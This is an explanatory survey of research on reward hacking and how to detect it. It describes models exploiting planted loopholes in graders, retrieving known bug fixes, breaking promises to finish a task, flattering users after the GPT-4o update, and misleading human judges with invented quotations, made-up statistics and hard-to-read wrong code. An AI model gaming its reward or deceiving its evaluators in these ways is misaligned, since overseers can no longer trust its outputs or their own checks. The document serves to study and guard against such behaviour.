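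In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks and trained models with and without them. In one mathematics setup, the "problem ID" in the prompt was the correct answer. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and the model learned to solve the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result. In a coding setup, the reward also went to any program containing the word "else".

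The researchers then used a counterfactual test to label individual responses, counting a response as hacking if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. For the planted answers, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. For the faulty checkers, they graded the same response with a sound checker.

These labels don't depend on the model's written reasoning, which often looked normal. They also show that KL divergence from the starting model, a more familiar warning sign, rose in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking, so a large divergence alone wouldn't have identified the problem.

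When the hint is wrong, a model that can solve the problem but trusts the prompt may switch to the wrong answer, and it would then be labelled a hacker. Running the task without a hint as well would distinguish this model from one that can't do the mathematics. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the same labels in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, but found that they don't apply to multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by guessing and researchers can't prevent this without changing the task. For those questions, they had another language model judge the reasoning, so the labels again depend on a judge that may be wrong.

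Ordinary benchmarks also have loopholes. Old bugs have known fixes, which a model can look up if it has access to the web or the project's history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, examined runs on SWE-Bench Pro for the company that makes the code editor Cursor. In 63% of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the fix. Its score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0% when the history was sealed and internet access was restricted, according to Hyrax (2026).

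This drop is much smaller than one would expect from the 63%. If the 63% is a share of the 87.1%, the model retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it couldn't. It could apparently pass roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Finding that a model used a shortcut therefore doesn't show that it needed one. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, so some of the 14 points may not have come from retrieved fixes.

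Developers can use the same test to help explain a fallen reference score by applying it to the policy before and after training. Suppose the average reward rises from 60 to 80 while the reference score falls. With the suspected loophole closed, the old policy scores 58. If the new one scores 59, almost all of the gain came from the loophole, and there is no reason to think the model surpassed its references. If the new one scores 77, this loophole explains little of the gain. Other loopholes may still explain it, because the test covers only those someone has thought of. Even if no loophole is involved, the outputs could have gotten worse in a way the reward doesn't measure.

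### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Developers may suspect that a policy games its reward without knowing which loophole to close. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for a more general tendency. They asked whether a model does what it believes the grader rewards, even when the users or developers want something else. The method has four steps:

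1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and the developers prefer the opposite.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies hold opposite beliefs.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behavior.

The grader's and the users' preferences both have to change. If the documents said only that the grader likes a certain coding style, a helpful model might assume that users like it too and adopt it for their sake, as the team observed in early experiments. When the documents say that the grader likes the style and users dislike it, the model can't please both.

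The team first tried the method on models it had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target. The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to finish the job.

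| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended much more on how the documents described its grader. In another experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests increased the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points. But the documents can have side effects. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because so much of their text was about honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more reliable than either copy's rate alone.

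When a reference score has fallen, a large difference is a reason to suspect gaming, because a model that follows its grader is likely to exploit the grader's errors when it finds them. But the result describes the model's general tendency on the tasks tested and doesn't show whether a particular output is good. Where the grader is right, a model that follows it may write better programs than the references. The test also requires training the model further, so an outsider who can only prompt the model can't run it.

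A small difference doesn't rule out gaming either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn actions that earn a high reward without any idea of a reward or a grader. The captioning model that added "motion stance p" to its descriptions almost certainly had no beliefs about its grader, yet it gamed its reward thoroughly.

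## When human judges are the final check

No test suite can check a summary or a translation, so the final check is usually to have people judge the new outputs without knowing which system made them. Several of the earlier studies used this method to distinguish better summaries and captions from garbled ones. But a policy trained on human preferences learns what people approve of, which includes some wrong answers, so human judges can make the same mistakes as the learned reward.

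### A comparison that could settle a case

When the learned reward has risen and the reference score has fallen, a developer could look for the cause as follows:

1. Take a random sample of inputs that played no part in training.
2. For each input, pair the new policy's output with the old policy's and, in a separate comparison, with the reference. Shuffle the order and hide the sources.
3. Recruit judges who didn't label the reward's training data and who know the subject well enough to spot errors.
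4. Give them the source, such as the full article, and enough time to check the output against it.
5. Ask them to mark factual errors first, and only then to say which output reads better.
6. Mix in outputs that experts have already found to be right or wrong, including wrong ones from the new policy, to measure how often the judges approve a wrong output.

The comparison with the old policy shows whether training improved the outputs, and the comparison with the references shows whether the outputs are better than the labels. The analysis should also correct for length, as the Reddit team did.

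Judges should rate accuracy and style separately because they tend to merge the two. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and reduced a long list of criteria to a few general impressions. Expert error annotation requires judges to point to each error instead of giving a general impression, and it showed that translations chosen by a metric had lost accuracy.

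Experts also need to know which errors to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested a system that answers questions about research papers. They all checked its answers against the papers, but most didn't check its citations, probably because they had little time and didn't know that language models often invent references.

### How many comparisons it takes

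If people really prefer the new outputs with probability *p*, the number of independent comparisons needed to show it is about

*n* = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) )² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
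| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If judges call 20% of pairs a tie and the analysis drops them, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 980 comparisons. Having several people judge each pair, as in the captioning study, also raises the number of judgments needed, because their verdicts are correlated. With ten judges per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 2,200 before accounting for ties.

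Random mistakes by judges also raise the number of comparisons needed. If the new output is better in 60% of pairs but judges recognize the better one only 70% of the time, they will choose the new output in 54% of pairs. Detecting that preference takes about 1,200 comparisons, instead of the 194 needed if judges made no mistakes.

A larger sample doesn't help against a bias that the judges share, such as a taste for confident phrasing.

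### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people approved more of a model's outputs after reward training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although hardly any more of them were correct. The study used two tasks with known right answers. In QuALITY, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

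The team trained 7-billion-parameter models in three setups, two for question answering and one for programming. One question-answering reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The other came from people's judgments of answers and arguments like those in the task. The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

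The researchers then had people evaluate outputs for 250 questions per dataset. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and 3 minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reward training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

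| Setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any setup. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up wrong more often than a coin toss would be. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there can't be due to the model failing different questions.

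Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, so a few gullible judges don't explain the increase either, although the programming result rests on only ten people. The judges also tried at least as hard with the trained model as with the starting model. They used the full 3 minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

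Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards, so those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, probably caused the earlier results.

### How the outputs misled people

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. An argument might start by defending one answer and end up supporting the other, or cite evidence unrelated to the question. After training, these arguments were more consistent and used well-chosen quotations, some of them invented. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits, and one judge cited them as a reason to agree.

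The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so judges found them harder to read and relied on tests instead. A wrong program from the starting model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but one from the trained model could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case, the judge caught the error in the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

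The programming reward was close to how the judges checked programs. In a pilot study, the judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's verdicts correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges, so training on this reward in effect trained the model to pass a quick human check.

### Missing text during training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the training setup. The reward models for question answering weren't given the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. It therefore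 had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue better. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the setup with the general reward, but with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages therefore explain most of the improvement, but the older model or its instructions may also have contributed to the original decline.

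The other two setups had similar faults. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage. In programming, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun either setup or repeat any of the human evaluations.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the text is a realistic stand-in for people with limited time, who can't check every answer against a long text, and that many developers also have to shorten their inputs. They still describe the deception as unintended, because they didn't design the prompts or the rewards to encourage it.

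The critics are more convincing about the cause. The paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing text, which most developers would treat as a bug. But the judges had the passages, and they still approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers after training. The study therefore shows that human approval can rise even when correctness doesn't, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, especially since the models were small and old by current standards and the judges had little time.

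### When to doubt the approval rate

Judges' errors affect an approval rate just as faulty tests affect a pass rate. If judges approve a share *t* of correct outputs and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of outputs that are correct is

*q* = (approval − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose judges approve 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and approve 50% of all outputs. Then 40% of the outputs are correct. After reward training, approval rises to 60%. If the judges' error rates haven't changed, 60% of the outputs are now correct. But if the judges still approve 80% of correct outputs and now approve 47% of wrong ones, only about 39% are correct, and the model hasn't improved.

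The programming results fit the second explanation. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If accuracy stayed the same, the 18.3-point rise in false approvals among the 65% of programs that were incorrect would add 11.9 points to overall approval, most of the observed 14.3-point rise.

Developers therefore have to measure the judges' error rates on the new policy's own outputs, because rates measured before training may no longer apply. If approval rises but a sound measure of correctness does not, the judges are more likely to be wrong than the measure. But if the measure is an answer key with errors, adjudication may show that the judges were right, as it did for the model's physics answers. Where no sound measure exists, experts can thoroughly check a small sample of outputs.

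### Labelers who rewarded copying

Judges can also be right about accuracy and still reward something the developers didn't want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's earlier summarization project, whose problems led the Reddit team to train its labelers so carefully. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model's average ROUGE scores were lower than a supervised model's (11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit and 28.7 against 31.1 on news), so it seemed to have surpassed its labels.

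The model mostly copied its source text, taking 98% of its sentences directly from the article on news and 71% from the post on Reddit. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the reference summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, although copying an opening takes no skill at summarizing.

The labelers had some reason for their choice. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers used this shortcut, and they describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers judged.

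The agreement rates were an early hint of such a mismatch. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labelers only 46% of the time (chance would be 25%). The same company supplied labelers for both training and evaluation, which the paper calls "perilous". New judges would have been more independent, but with the same instructions they might have rewarded copying too.

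### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A product release shows the same weakness on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

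Before the release, automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It completed the release on April 25. By April 27 it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

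The company's A/B tests count thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were hardly independent of a reward that included the same kind of vote. A larger test would have had the same problem. There were fewer expert testers, but they judged the model against a written description of how it should behave, not by whether they enjoyed the conversation.

OpenAI now says it will block releases over such behavior even when A/B tests look good. It gives no figures and calls its diagnosis an early assessment, so it's unclear how much the votes contributed compared with the other changes.

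### Speech that listeners can hardly rank

Human judgments also become less informative as outputs approach human quality. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compared listeners' choices between computer-generated recordings of the same text. Individual listeners agreed with a clear majority 88.7% of the time where many recordings had audible flaws, but only 76.4% of the time for four commercial systems with clean audio.

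These figures leave out pairs without a clear majority. When the researchers split each pair's 15 listeners into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time for the commercial systems, compared with 81% for the flawed recordings. Ratings on a fixed scale have a related problem near the top, where two very good systems get almost the same score even if one is slightly better.

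The researchers also trained a speech model on several automatic quality scores, then tested the results with 30 listeners and with UTMOS, a score they had kept out of training.

| Reward | Held-out UTMOS | Listeners' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.51 | 2,098 ± 101 |
| SCOREQ, a single quality score | 1.26 | 1,675 ± 115 |
| UTMOSv2, a single quality score | 4.30 | 1,915 ± 109 |
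| Equal mix of two quality scores and word accuracy | 4.56 | 2,125 ± 95 |

Training on SCOREQ raised that score almost to its maximum while the speech degenerated into padding. Listeners easily noticed the decline. The starting model's 423-point lead on the usual Elo scale means they would choose it about 92% of the time. The mixed reward's 27-point lead means a win rate of only 54%. Confirming that lead would take about 1,200 direct comparisons, but the whole test had 300, spread over nine versions of the model. A test of this size could detect a collapse but not a small improvement or decline, so a tie between two good systems is weak evidence that they are equally good.

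### Experts, more time and AI assistance

Experts can miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if they reviewed 1,000 outputs of which 100 were wrong, they would object to 134, of which only 44 would be wrong. They would accept the other 866, of which 56 would be wrong, so expert approval would reduce the error rate only from 10% to 6.5%. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had recognized a problem.

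There is less direct evidence about how time affects judges. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits, and they suggest studying less and more capable judges in future work. But the right answers in QuALITY came from people without a time limit, so judges with enough time to read the whole passage would probably have made fewer mistakes.

AI assistance can make human judges more accurate, depending on what the assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers check 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's responses.

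| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Human judges helped because their mistakes differed from the AI's. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Search results and quotations improved the human judgments, but when people saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence instead, they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance began to harm their judgments.

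A broader follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains on 1,886 questions from nine sources. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but where they were wrong it rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The assistance mostly led people to adopt correct answers and did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes, which is the most important part of checking a reward-trained policy.

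Xu and colleagues also had the AI divide each question into smaller ones and ask people about the ones it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, the dataset on which reward training had misled judges, but the test included only about 30 QuALITY questions. The method made no difference on three datasets about detecting deception, probably because it divided up the topic of a conversation rather than the question of whether the AI was being deceptive.

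Results from legal work are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked requests for court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded. With an AI assistant, they became more accurate overall and caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. But the assistant had not been trained to win these reviewers' approval. If an assistant shares the learned reward's errors, judges who follow its advice no longer evaluate independently.
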